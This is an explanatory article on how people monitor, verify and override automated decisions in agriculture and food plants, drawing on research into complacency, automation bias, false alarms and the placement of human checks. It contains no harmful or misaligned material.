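# Human oversight of automated decision systems in agriculture and food production

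## What people oversee on automated farms and in food plants

Human oversight means monitoring and checking an automated system's decisions, and intervening when necessary to keep them acceptable. In agriculture and food production, these decisions are mostly small and very frequent, such as where to steer a tractor, which cows to flag as suspect, how much fertiliser to apply to a strip of ground, and whether a batch of milk has been heated enough. The people in charge are responsible for all of these decisions, although machines make most of them.

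On a dairy farm with, for example, 140 cows and two milking robots, each cow walks into a milking stall in her own time instead of being herded into a parlour at five in the morning. The machine reads her electronic tag, and software determines whether she is due for milking. If she is, an arm cleans her teats, attaches the cups and removes them when the milk stops. The software also lists cows that have stayed away too long, cows whose milking ended early, and alarms from the machine.

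The farmer's day starts with those lists. In *The right routine for robotic milking*, Gerbitz and Core recommend checking the live screens for two minutes to find cows that need attention, then making two or three rounds to fetch cows, spending 15 to 20 minutes checking and cleaning the robots, and walking through the herd. (Core works for DeLaval, which sells milking robots, and Gerbitz is a consultant on them.) The daily list in UW–Madison Extension's *AMS Daily Weekly Maintenance Checklists* (2025) adds checking how the arm of the automatic milking system (AMS) moves and closely observing any cow whose last milking was incomplete.

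Fetching cows takes up a good part of the time people spend overseeing milking robots. UW–Madison Extension's *Encouraging Voluntary Visits in Automatic Milking Systems* cites a Tennessee study in which 5% of the herd was on the fetch list on any given day, which would be seven of the 140 cows. Farmers estimated that fetching took around 50 minutes per robot per day, with answers ranging from 5 to 120 minutes. Cows are listed only because they have not visited the robot often enough, but the list also helps find sick cows. In *Impact of parity and days in milk on fetch cow status* (2024), cows with a health event had 3.8 times the odds of being on it (confidence interval 2.2 to 6.4). Goldsmith, in *Best Practices for Fetching Cows in Automatic Milking Systems*, therefore wants farmers to ask at each fetch whether the cow is sick.

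Lely, the Dutch maker of the Astronaut robot, also advises farmers to watch one complete milking at each robot every day, to see whether the brushes reach the teats and to listen for odd noises. Ag Proud's *15 minutes a day keeps the robot surprises at bay* recommends writing down small things, such as a gate that closes more slowly than usual. Gerbitz and Core want each cow to visit 2.5 to three times a day, so this herd should make 350 to 420 visits a day. A farmer who follows Lely's advice watches two of them from start to finish. For the rest, she relies on the robots' records, apart from what she sees when she fetches cows.

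### The main kinds of system and how common they are

Estimates of farm automation differ widely depending on whether they count farmers or acres. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) asked farmers whether they had used any precision agriculture in the past year, which included satellite guidance, electronic tags and robotic milking. According to USDA's *Technology Use (Farm Computer Usage and Ownership)* (2025), 22% had in 2025, down from 27% in 2023. But farm-supply dealers in Purdue University's *2025 Precision Agriculture Dealership Survey* (2025) estimated that farmers used automatic steering on 74% of the acres in their area.

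The USDA and dealer figures can both be true, because USDA counts farms and the dealers estimated acres. USDA defines a farm as any place that sells $1,000 worth of produce a year, and small farms rarely buy this equipment. USDA's *Precision agriculture use increases with farm size and varies widely by technology* shows that 70% of large crop farms and 52% of midsize ones used automatic steering in 2023. Agriculture Dive reported USDA's figure for small farms as 9%. The dealers are mostly Midwestern, and they were guessing at acreage. Acreage is probably still the better measure for oversight, because it shows how much of the crop depends on the machine.

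With automatic steering, a driver still sits in the cab while satellite positioning keeps the tractor on its line. Driverless machines are much rarer. In February 2025 the American machinery maker John Deere (2025) released a camera kit that lets certain tractors till without a driver. A Deere manager said in AgriNews' *John Deere brings autonomous tillage operation to farmers* (2025) that the farmer pulls into a mapped field, sets the tillage, adjusts the tool and leaves. The farmer is then a remote supervisor, a person who oversees one or more machines without being on board, and has to know the machine's operational design domain, the stated conditions in which the autonomous function is meant to work. Nine months after the release, the headline of DTN Progressive Farmer's *Deere Autonomy Still a Work in Progress* (2025) was a fair description. Dealers surveyed by Purdue estimated that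 driverless grain carts were used on 5% of acres in 2025 and weeding robots on 2%. Driverless carts and sprayers that find weeds by camera were both still mostly in single digits in CropLife's *Precision Ag's Changing Landscape* (2026), but drone spraying is growing faster.

Livestock sensors sit on a collar, leg band or ear tag and record movement or chewing. Software compares the readings with the animal's usual pattern and flags cows that may be in heat or ill. There is little data on how widely these sensors are used. *Smart Enough?*, a survey of Italian dairy farms, found collars on 28 of 53 farms and ear-tag sensors on four, but the sample is too small to generalise from. Milking robots are better documented. They produced 6% of US milk in 2021, according to USDA's *Robotic milking gains ground, especially among midsized dairies*, and about one Dutch dairy farm in three had them in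 2023, according to Melkvee's *Robot populairst bij nieuwbouw of renovatie* (2024). *Comparative Evaluation of a Domestic Automatic Milking System and a Commercial System* gives a world total of 50,000 robots, with 99% of them in Europe and Canada, which does not fit the US figure. That would leave 500 robots for the rest of the world, including the US, enough to milk perhaps 35,000 cows, while the US herd has more than nine million. Computerised feeding is less conspicuous than robotic milking but more widespread in the US. McFadden and Raff (2026), in *Precision Dairy Farming, Robotic Milking, and Profitability in the United States*, found that farms using it produced roughly half of US milk in 2021.

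Crop advice software uses soil tests, yield maps, weather data and images to recommend how much nitrogen to apply, when to irrigate and whether to spray. Dealers in Purdue's survey reported that some data analysis service was used on 31% of acres in 2025, up from 13% in 2017. In a second article on the 2026 survey, CropLife (2026) reported that dealers who use artificial intelligence use it most for analysing images and less for recommendations, and that most dealers worry it will miss conditions specific to their area. The farmer usually makes the final decision. As Duan and Fleming-Muñoz (2026) point out in *AI isn't likely to wipe out all farming jobs*, the farmer also bears the loss if an irrigation system waters at the wrong time and damages the crop.

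Food plants also use two other kinds of automated system, camera inspection and automatic process control. In camera inspection, a camera above the conveyor photographs each fruit, fillet or package, software grades the picture, and an air jet or arm removes the rejects. Automatic process control keeps a physical quantity such as temperature or flow at its set value by continuously measuring and correcting it. Good figures for either are scarce. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 3,000 new industrial robots in the US food industry in 2025, a rise of 30%, but this count excludes inspection cameras and process controllers.

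### Monitoring, verification and intervention

Monitoring means watching a system or process while it runs. Examples are the farmer's two-minute look at the screens and a dairy plant operator following the temperature trace of a pasteuriser, which heats milk (commonly to 72 °C for 15 seconds) to kill disease-causing bacteria. Pasteurising is a typical critical control point, a step in food production where control is essential to prevent a hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level. In food safety plans, "monitoring" has a narrower meaning, the planned measurement of a control parameter. An instrument can do this with nobody in the room, so two people who agree that a step is monitored may disagree about whether a person is watching it.

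Verification means checking that the system's output or control is right, using evidence other than that output. The farmer verifies by standing beside the robot and watching the brushes, or by drawing some milk by hand from a cow on the alert list and looking at it. The plant's technician verifies by comparing the pasteuriser's thermometer with a calibrated one, or by testing the milk for an enzyme that proper pasteurisation destroys. If the thermometer reads two degrees too high, the temperature trace will look perfect while the milk runs too cold, and watching the screen more closely won't reveal the error.

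Intervention means stopping, correcting or overriding the system. For example, a farmer might take a faulty robot out of service, or a plant operator might send underheated milk back through the heater or hold the batch. Intervention often requires a manual fallback, which is the ability to carry on safely by hand when the automation is unavailable. A farm that scrapped its old milking parlour when it installed robots has little manual fallback.

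The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions, sets out a similar scheme in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). In it, oversight consists of monitoring the system's operations, evaluating its decisions and being able to intervene. "Evaluating" is looser than verification, since a person can evaluate a decision using only what the system shows her.

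### Four stages of automation

What a person has to check depends on how much of the job the machine does. In 2000, the human-factors researchers Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed dividing the job into four stages, each of which a designer can automate fully, partly or not at all. Weed control involves all four stages.

| Stage | The machine's part | What remains for the person |
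|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | A drone photographs the field | Make sure the pictures cover the whole field; find the weeds in them |
| Analysing it | Software marks the patches it classes as weeds | Walk to some marked and some unmarked patches and compare; decide what to do |
| Choosing an action | Software proposes a herbicide and a dose for each patch | Weigh the proposal against what the software lacks, such as a neighbour's sensitive crop; approve or refuse |
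| Carrying it out | The sprayer opens and shuts its own nozzles | Set limits beforehand, stop the sprayer if it goes wrong, inspect the rows afterwards |

Further down the table, the person does less of the work and has less time to object. A sprayer that finds weeds by camera completes all the stages in the moment between imaging a weed and spraying it. Nobody can approve the decision for each plant, so a person has to check the settings before the run and the field afterwards. The person also loses situation awareness (knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next), which manual work used to provide.

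The same machine can reach different stages for different decisions. The milking robot carries milking through to the last stage, but for illness it stops at the second. It flags a possible illness on a screen, and people still diagnose and treat the cow. A farmer who thinks of the robot as simply "automatic" may overlook this difference.

Leaving the third stage to a person gives that person less control than it seems to, because the earlier stages have already shaped the choice. For example, a grower who picks from a software shortlist of three maize hybrids never considers the ones the software left out. The EDPS therefore advises organisations to presume that a decision is automated wherever people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, and to organise oversight as if the system were acting alone.

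### Counting right and wrong alerts

Many of these systems sort animals or products into two groups, such as sick and healthy or sound and defective, and three ratios describe how well they do it. In a hypothetical example, software screens 1,000 cows in one day, and 20 of them are ill.

| | Ill | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| No alert | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

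Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags (16 of 20, or 80%). Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged (931 of 980, or 95%). Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that are true cases (16 of 65, or about 25%).

Sellers can quote high sensitivity and specificity, but the person checking the alerts is more affected by PPV, the share of alerts that are correct. Here, that person finds about three healthy cows for every sick one. This can happen even if the software works as well as its maker promised, because illness is rare and a small error rate among 980 healthy cows produces more alerts than the sick cows do. If 100 of the 1,000 cows were ill, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 80 true alerts and 45 false ones, and PPV would rise to 64%.

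Following up every alert measures the system's PPV but not its sensitivity, because the four missed cows never triggered an alert. To find them, someone has to examine animals that the system passed. A food plant can also introduce a known defect or false output, called a seeded fault, to see whether the machine or the operator catches it.

The same table illustrates several terms for human error. An omission error is failing to act because the system gave no alert, as when a farmer misses the four sick cows. A commission error is acting on a wrong output, as when she treats one of the 49 healthy cows because of the alert alone. Such errors often result from automation complacency, which is checking an automated system less often than its reliability and the stakes warrant, or automation bias, which is giving a system's output more weight than the other available evidence justifies. People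 can also trust a system too little. Algorithm aversion is preferring human advice to a system's advice of equal or better quality. For example, a farmer who has walked out to 49 healthy cows may ignore the next alert even if the software has a better record than she does of spotting sick cows.

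## Why operators stop checking

False alerts give a farmer an obvious reason to stop checking, but people also stop checking machines that are almost always right. Psychologists have studied that problem for decades, mainly with pilots, radiologists, airport screeners, control-room crews and university students. A later section covers studies of drivers in tractor simulators, but none of the experiments in this section took place on a farm or in a food plant. It is therefore an assumption that their findings hold for a dairy herd or a packing line.

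### Attention moves to other work

Operators with several tasks give most of their attention to the ones that need it. A machine that runs well for weeks needs very little, so they check it less often and are probably working on something else when it fails.

Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh demonstrated this in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993). Forty people took part in two experiments, working in 30-minute sessions on a simple flight simulator. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine watched for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. For some people, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were catching substantially fewer of its failures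 than people with the changing one. When monitoring was the only task, people caught failures well with either routine, so the gauges themselves were not hard to read.

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research that followed. They concluded that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention, that it affects both experts and beginners, and that simple practice doesn't remove it.

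The automation in the 1993 experiments failed often, whereas good equipment may run for months without a fault. Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, used more realistic reliability. In two studies, participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching several displays for failures. Bailey and Scerbo also tested whether participants would notice a single automation failure over three sessions. Realistic reliability severely impaired monitoring. As the system became more reliable, people trusted it more and monitored it less well. Their monitoring also got worse with experience, and was worst when the displays took more thought to interpret. A single failure per person is a coarse measure, since each participant either catches it or doesn't, but it is closer than the 1993 design to what a farmer faces with a good milking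 robot.

Bailey's 2004 dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, appears to report the same two studies. Bailey also found that people who reported more trust in automation and more frequent use of it monitored worse overall. This correlation doesn't show that lowering someone's trust would improve their monitoring.

Reports from working pilots suggest that competing tasks also keep operators from checking. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) describes an analysis of 143 aviation incidents by Debra Jones and Mica Endsley, who looked for the point at which pilots had lost track of the situation. The main problem was failure to monitor, most often because another task distracted the pilot and less often because the pilot relied too much on automation. Gawron's example is the 1972 Eastern Air Lines crash near Miami, in which the crew were busy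 with a landing-gear light and didn't notice that the aircraft was descending. The incidents came from voluntary reports by aviation staff, and pilots may find it easier to admit to distraction than to misplaced trust. Even so, the finding is relevant to a farmer who hopes to oversee a robot while doing other jobs.

### Long watches and rare faults

People also miss more when their only task is to watch for a long time. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth wanted to know why radar operators missed faint echoes late in a watch. He had people look for two hours at a pointer that moved round a blank dial in equal steps and occasionally took a double step. Within the first half hour, they began to miss more of the double steps. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. It applies best to signals that appear only briefly, such as a warning light that flashes once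 or a bruised apple on a moving belt.

People miss more targets when targets are rare, even if they can look for as long as they like. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that vigilance experiments use fleeting signals, whereas a radiologist's image stays on the screen until she moves on. In a simulated baggage search described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cutting the share of images that contained a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate fourfold. Trained radiologists and airport security officers also miss more targets when they are rare. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained searchers missed at least 40% of targets in some studies where 10% or fewer of the images contained one.

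There are two main explanations for why searchers miss rare targets. After finding nothing in a hundred images, a searcher may give up sooner on the next one, and she may also want more evidence before she reports a target. Eye-tracking research covered in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* supports the first explanation, since people look at fewer objects per image when targets are rare. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, larger rewards for rare targets improved detection, but rarity still affected performance more than reward did.

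How well people search depends partly on what they expect to find. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students searched arrays of 12 letters for a T among Ls. In one block of 250 arrays, 10% contained a T. In another block, the researchers added 50 arrays and, after each of these, showed students whether there had been a T and where it was. For about half the students, all 50 added arrays contained a T and were scattered through the block, which raised the overall share with a T from 10% to 25%. The researchers scored only the original 250 arrays, where Ts were as rare as before. Students found more of these Ts in the block with the added arrays, and false alarms stayed at about 2% or less. They also searched for longer before answering that there was no T, about 3.0 seconds against 2.8. A later experiment in the same paper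 suggested that students improved because they expected more targets, and not because of the feedback alone. They improved mainly at finding targets that resembled the added ones, so seeding faults may do less to help operators find faults that look different.

It is less clear how strongly the effect applies to people who never learn what they missed. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes a road-hazard task in which rarity made people miss more hazards only if they received feedback on their answers. Studies of blood-cell identification found the same pattern. With feedback, people keep learning that "nothing there" was the right answer, so they give it more readily. A packing-line inspector who rarely hears about missed defects may therefore be less affected by rarity than the baggage experiments suggest, but this needs testing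 before anyone relies on it.

Automation makes faults rarer for the person who checks its output. Suppose that 20 apples in every 1,000 are bad and that a camera grader removes 19 of them. The proportion of bad apples reaching the inspector falls from one in 50 to one in 981. This makes her job much harder, so a plant manager can't assume that she will catch the same share of bad apples as before.

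### Too many false alarms

Operators also start ignoring alarms when too many are false. In laboratory studies in the 1990s, James Bliss and colleagues found that most people answered alarms about as often as the alarms turned out to be true. If one alarm in four is real, many people will answer roughly one in four. They can't tell which ones are real, so they ignore some real alarms along with the false ones.

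A maker can reduce false alarms by raising the system's alert threshold, but the system will then miss more true cases. Suppose the maker of the hypothetical software that screened 1,000 cows in the previous section lowers the threshold to catch more ill cows, raising sensitivity from 80% to 95%. If the readings of ill and healthy cows follow normal curves of equal width, specificity falls from 95% to 80%.

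| | Original threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Ill cows flagged, of 20 | 16 | 19 |
| Healthy cows flagged, of 980 | 49 | 196 |
| PPV | 25% | 9% |

The new setting flags three more ill cows a day and 147 more healthy ones. If the farmer responds by checking only a random tenth of the alerts, she will find about two ill cows a day, compared with the 16 she would have found by checking every alert under the old setting.

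Wickens, Clegg and colleagues note that, in experiments on alerting systems, false alarms harmed people's work with automation more than misses did. One likely reason is that operators discover every false alarm they follow up but may never learn of a miss. Manufacturers still have a reason to prefer false alarms, because a customer is more likely to complain about a cow that died without an alert than about an unnecessary trip to check on one. Most of this research used alarms in simulators, where ignoring one has little consequence for the participant. The section on livestock covers how often farmers leave real alerts unchecked.

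### Deference to a confident answer

Sometimes operators do check, and still follow the machine despite the evidence in front of them. The best-known demonstration is a 1992 study in which Kathleen Mosier and colleagues gave pilots a simulated engine fire. An automated checklist that did part of the diagnosis for the pilots wrongly advised them to shut down the engine that wasn't burning, although other cockpit indicators contradicted it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) recounts that 75% of the pilots followed the advice, while only 25% made the same mistake with a traditional checklist.

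Similar cases occur in medicine. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which wrong suggestions from a computer made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms. The least experienced were the most likely to follow the suggestions. But a study by Mosier found that experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones. Jovchevski and colleagues also cite a 2017 review of automation bias in people doing a single task, such as interpreting a heart trace. Divided attention therefore can't fully explain automation bias, even if it explains much of complacency.

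Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, in which someone follows a system without consulting easily available contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, in which she has seen that evidence and follows the system anyway. A dairy farmer would show the weak form if she treated a cow for mastitis (an udder infection) because the screen listed the cow, without drawing a little milk to look at. She would show the strong form if she drew the milk, saw that it was normal and found no other sign of illness, but still treated the cow because "the computer must have picked something up". Telling her to look at the milk would help in the first case but not in the second, where she also needs a reason to believe her own evidence.

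People can keep deferring to a system even when it is visibly failing. Gawron describes an experiment by Victor Riley in which pilots could choose whether to let an automatic aid sort characters into letters and numbers. A third kept using it throughout a period when it was failing. In an earlier version with students, though, participants used the aid only 35% of the time under normal conditions and 50% under a high workload. Many people who defer to a machine in one task would probably rather do another by hand, so measuring someone's general trust in technology isn't enough to predict how they will treat a particular machine.

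### Does more automation make failures worse?

If people's attention drifts from reliable machines, automating more of a job should help in routine operation and hurt when the machine fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack model, because a taller tree falls harder. In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues pooled 18 experiments and found that more automation improved people's routine performance and lightened their workload, but reduced their situation awareness and worsened their performance when the automation failed. These problems were most likely once automation went from analysing information to choosing actions, the step from the second to the third of the four stages described earlier. By this account, software that marks weedy patches on a map is less risky than software that also picks the herbicide.

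Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the model on licensed nuclear operating crews. The crews carried out realistic procedures with different degrees of automation in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a plant's whole control room. The expected effects on workload and on performance during failures did not appear. Situation awareness rose as automation increased, whereas the model predicts that it falls.

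Defenders of the model can point to more evidence and tighter experimental control. In a simple laboratory task, the experimenter can change only the degree of automation and test enough people to detect a moderate effect. Failing to find an effect is weaker evidence than finding one, particularly in studies of licensed crews, who are expensive and hard to recruit in large numbers. Crew members also have colleagues, written procedures and years of training, any of which might catch a failure that a lone student would miss. The model could therefore be right about individuals even if a good crew compensates for the effect.

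That defence works less well against the finding on situation awareness, because a small sample can hide an effect but is a less convincing explanation for one that runs the other way. Jamieson and Skraaning can reasonably say that automation may free a skilled operator to think about the whole plant instead of the next valve, and that this benefit can't appear in tasks designed for students. They advise caution in applying results from simple work to complex work, and don't claim to have shown that automation is harmless.

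A farmer resembles the crews in some ways and the students in others. She may know her cows as well as an operator knows a reactor, but she usually works alone, has no licence to renew, and never rehearses a robot failure in a simulator. Nobody has established which resemblance matters more. It is sensible to treat poor performance during failures as a real risk on farms and to measure it, for example by timing how long people take to notice a fault and get the cows milked another way.

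### When skipping a check makes sense

So far, every skipped check has looked like a lapse. But checking takes time that a farmer could spend on something else, and some checks aren't worth it. A check pays when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that something is wrong, d is the chance that the check will find it, L is the loss avoided by finding it now, and c is the cost of the check, including the other work it displaces.

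Some invented prices show when the alerts in the table above are worth acting on. Suppose that visiting a flagged cow costs $5 of the farmer's time, that she recognises an ill cow 80% of the time, and that treating the cow today instead of tomorrow saves $40. At the original threshold, PPV is 25%, so a visit is worth 0.25 × 0.8 × $40, or $8, and she should go. At the lower threshold, PPV is 9% and a visit is worth about $2.80, so she would lose money by going. For a cow with no alert, the chance of illness is 4 in 935 and a visit is worth 14 cents. No farmer would check all 935 cows for 14 cents each, so some omission errors will happen however careful she is.

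A similar calculation gives a sensible interval for routine checks, such as watching the brushes of a milking robot. If a fault can begin at any time and the farmer checks every T days, it goes unnoticed for T/2 days on average. If faults begin at a rate of r per day and each costs k per day until someone finds it, the average daily cost of checks and faults together is

c/T + r × k × T/2

which is lowest when T = √(2c/(r × k)). With a $5 check, one fault every 200 days and a loss of $40 a day, the best interval is about seven days. Checking daily would cost about $5.10 a day in time and losses, checking weekly about $1.40, and checking monthly about $3.20. If the robot becomes four times as reliable, the best interval doubles to 14 days. Greater reliability justifies fewer checks, but never none. The formula assumes that a check always finds the fault and that nothing else would reveal it.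 Lely's advice to watch one milking at each robot every day makes sense if a check is cheaper than this or a fault costs more.

The psychologist Neville Moray used this kind of reasoning to criticise complacency research. Someone who checks a reliable instrument exactly as often as she should will still miss some failures that happen between checks, so a missed failure is not enough to show complacency. The researcher also has to show that she checked less often than the reliability and the stakes warranted, which requires counting her checks and working out how many were justified. Many experiments, including the one from 1993, report only how many failures people detected.

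A farmer who does this calculation sensibly can still get it wrong if her estimate of p is out of date. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, studied how people notice that a system has become worse. Sixty people inspected smartphone screens for scratches with an automated aid that was right either 75% or 90% of the time in training. During the next 100 screens, its accuracy stayed the same or fell by five or ten percentage points without warning, and participants pressed a button if they thought it had declined. For participants to have an even chance of reporting a decline by the end of the 100 screens, accuracy had to fall by 2.5 points for the 75% aid and 4.6 points for the 90% aid. Participants were less sensitive to a decline in the better aid even though a five-point fall increases its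 errors by half, from 10 to 15 in every 100, and those of the worse aid by only a fifth.

People with the better aid were slower to suspect a decline, but they were also right more often when the aid hadn't changed, so calling them complacent would be too simple. According to the fitted curves, about 9% of them would report a decline when there was none, compared with 31% of those with the worse aid. Participants were told to verify every output and watch for a decline, and people with other work to do would probably take longer to notice one. The task is the closest in this section to camera inspection in a food plant, although the participants were not inspecting food.

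The calculation also gives the wrong answer when the person who saves the time doesn't bear the loss. A farmer who skips a visit saves $5, while the cow suffers from an untreated infection. A plant operator who skips a thermometer comparison saves a few minutes, and the people who drink the milk may fall ill. Both act rationally in their own interest but check too little. Training them to resist automation bias wouldn't correct this, because they aren't biased. Their employers or the law has to make the checks easier or require them.

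Bias is a failure to give evidence its proper weight. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that people show automation bias only when they had contrary evidence they could have used, and that errors caused by an unreasonable workload may not count. A worker who has two seconds to approve each of a machine's decisions may have no time to find contrary evidence, and in that case whoever set the pace is at fault.

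A manager can often tell whether an operator has good reasons for skipping checks by changing the conditions. An operator with good reasons will check more when a check becomes quicker, when a fault would do more damage, or when she learns that a software update has changed the machine's behaviour. If her checking stays the same after all of these changes, habit or misplaced trust is the more likely explanation.

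## Deciding where a person must check

Nobody on a farm or in a food plant has time to check every decision a machine makes, and many aren't worth checking. Whoever sets up the oversight has to choose which ones a person must check and when that person should step in.

The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, which Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission wrote for organisations of all kinds, describes three degrees of human involvement. A person can be in the loop, where nothing happens until she approves it; over the loop, where she supervises and can take control; or out of the loop, where the system acts without her. The Commission recommends choosing among them mainly by how severe and how likely the harm from a wrong decision would be. In a footnote, it adds that organisations may also consider whether the harm is reversible and whether a person could feasibly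 take part. For farm machinery, feasibility often decides the choice, because a machine may act in a fraction of a second.

### A procedure for placing checks

1. List the decisions, not the machines. A milking robot decides separately whether to milk a cow, whether to send her milk to the tank and whether to flag her as ill. Each decision can also go wrong in two directions.
2. Rate each decision by the harm a mistake would do, whether anyone could undo it, how much time there is before the harm occurs, and how well a person could judge the case in that time.
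3. Choose approval before the action, supervision during it, review afterwards, or an automatic safe stop with no person in the loop.
4. Add any check that the law requires, whatever the ratings suggest. The next section covers these.

Time is the first rating to consider because it rules out options. Approval suits decisions that could do serious or irreversible harm, but only if a person has time to judge them. Supervision suits faults that develop over minutes, such as a blocked nozzle. Review afterwards suits mistakes that are individually small or easy to correct. If serious harm can happen faster than a person can react, the machine has to stop by itself. If a person would have only the information the machine already has, checking will add little at any stage, and the money may be better spent on another sensor or test.

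Approval takes the most labour, so it helps to reserve it for a few cases. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), covers AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out tasks themselves. IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes and irreversible actions, and for unusual ones, such as a delivery route twice as long as the median. A farm could similarly let software set ordinary fertiliser doses but require approval for any dose at least twice the usual one.

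IMDA also recommends that systems refuse an action by default when no supervisor is available. That works for a batch of milk, which can wait in a tank, but not for the ventilation fans in a pig barn, where doing nothing could suffocate the animals. The default should be the safe state, and someone has to work out in advance what that is.

### Five decisions

The ratings below are judgements about a typical farm or plant, and anyone using them should redo them for her own.

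| Decision | Harm if wrong | Reversible? | Time | Can a person judge? | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spray a patch of weeds | Small per patch: wasted herbicide, damaged crop or surviving weeds | No, though someone can spray a missed patch later | A fraction of a second | Not on the move; well on foot afterwards | Approve settings, supervise the run, review the rows |
| Treat a flagged cow | Needless drugs, or an untreated illness | Partly | Hours | Well, by examining her | Approval before treatment |
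| Stop for an obstacle | Injury or death | No | Seconds or less | Too late from a distance | Automatic safe stop; a person approves the restart |
| Release a heated batch | Illness in many people | Only until it leaves the plant | Hours, if the plant holds it | Only with a separate measurement | Approval before release |
| Reject a carcass | Loss of sound meat | Until someone destroys it | Seconds on the line, minutes on a side rail | Well, with training | Automatic diversion, then approval before disposal |

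When a sprayer finds weeds by camera, one wrongly sprayed patch does little harm, but a wrong setting repeats the mistake across the whole field. The grower therefore prevents the most harm by checking the product, dose and field boundary before the run. If the software proposes a spray map the day before, she has time to check that too.

When the software flags a cow, the farmer can examine the animal and get evidence that the software lacks. Treating every flagged cow automatically would be quicker, but at the PPV of 25% in the earlier example, it would give drugs to about three healthy cows for every sick one.

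A remote supervisor may react too slowly to stop a tractor before it hits an obstacle. A tractor moving at 10 km/h covers 2.8 metres a second, so if the supervisor needs ten seconds to notice an alert, look at the camera picture and press stop, it will have gone 28 metres. Being on board doesn't guarantee a quick reaction either. EDPS recounts the 2018 crash in Arizona in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. The machine can safely decide to stop on its own, because a false stop wastes only a few minutes. A person should look before it restarts, because waiting does little harm and a wrong restart could kill someone.

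A plant manager's approval of a batch of heated milk is useful only if she has a second measurement, such as a reading from a calibrated thermometer or an enzyme test result. Holding the batch until she has that measurement usually costs little compared with a recall, which comes after people have drunk some of the milk.

A carcass on a moving line gets only a brief look. Diverting it to a side rail gives an inspector more time and does no lasting harm, but destroying it cannot be undone. In many countries, the law reserves the final decision for an official inspector. Wrongly passing a carcass as fit to eat has worse consequences than wrongly rejecting one, and an inspector who reviews only the machine's rejections will not catch that mistake.

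### What a second check adds

Suppose 1,000 diseased carcasses go down a line in a year and the machine misses 10% of them, so it flags 900 and passes 100. An inspector who reviews only the flagged carcasses can save sound meat by removing false alarms, but she never sees the 100 that the machine missed. If she also fails to recognise 20% of the diseased carcasses she reviews and overrules the machine on those, she releases another 180, and 280 get through in total.

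Now suppose that she examines every carcass without knowing what the machine decided, and the plant rejects any carcass that either of them flags. If their errors are independent, the share that both miss is

0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02

so only 20 get through. The cost is more false alarms. If she and the machine each wrongly flag 5% of sound carcasses, together they flag 1 − 0.95 × 0.95, or nearly 10%.

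The inspector misses twice as many carcasses as the machine, but she catches four-fifths of the ones it misses. Her check helps only because either of them can reject a carcass. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) distinguishes the opportunity (cases where the machine is wrong and the person right) from the risk (cases where the machine is right and the person wrong). Here the opportunity is 80 carcasses and the risk is 180. If the plant always followed the inspector, 200 would get through, compared with 100 for the machine alone.

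Independence is a strong assumption, though. The joint miss rate depends on how many of the machine's misses the person also misses. If the inspector misses 60% of them, the joint miss rate is 0.10 × 0.60, or 6%, even if her overall miss rate is still 20%. If she misses all of them, the joint rate stays at 10% and her check catches nothing the machine missed. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* calls the difference between the actual joint rate and the rate for independent errors excess joint error, which is four percentage points in the 60% case.

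People and machines often miss the same cases because those cases are hard. A mildly ill cow moves almost normally, so both the collar and the farmer may miss her illness. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* describes the same problem in medicine, where a second test that tends to agree with the first is less sensitive among the patients the first missed.

A person checking an automated system may also rely on the same evidence as the system. According to *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, a 2021 paper on evaluating tests such as those used in veterinary medicine, tests are independent if they rest on different biological principles, such as a physical examination and a tissue sample under the microscope. A farmer who gets a collar alert and then looks at the collar's activity graph has only one source of evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for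 Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models people who overlook this overlap and so count the shared evidence twice.

Seeing the machine's answer also makes a person's check less independent of the machine. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, had 42 students search pictures of circuit boards for defects. Some worked alone, and others received boards that a robot had supposedly inspected and marked. The marks were perfect for the first three-quarters of the session, and then the robot missed five defects. Students working alone missed 15% of these on average (finding 4.23 of the five), while those checking after the robot missed 34% (finding 3.30). Both groups searched for about as long and uncovered about as much of each picture, so timing the students would not have revealed the problem. The sample was small, but the task resembles camera inspection in a food plant.

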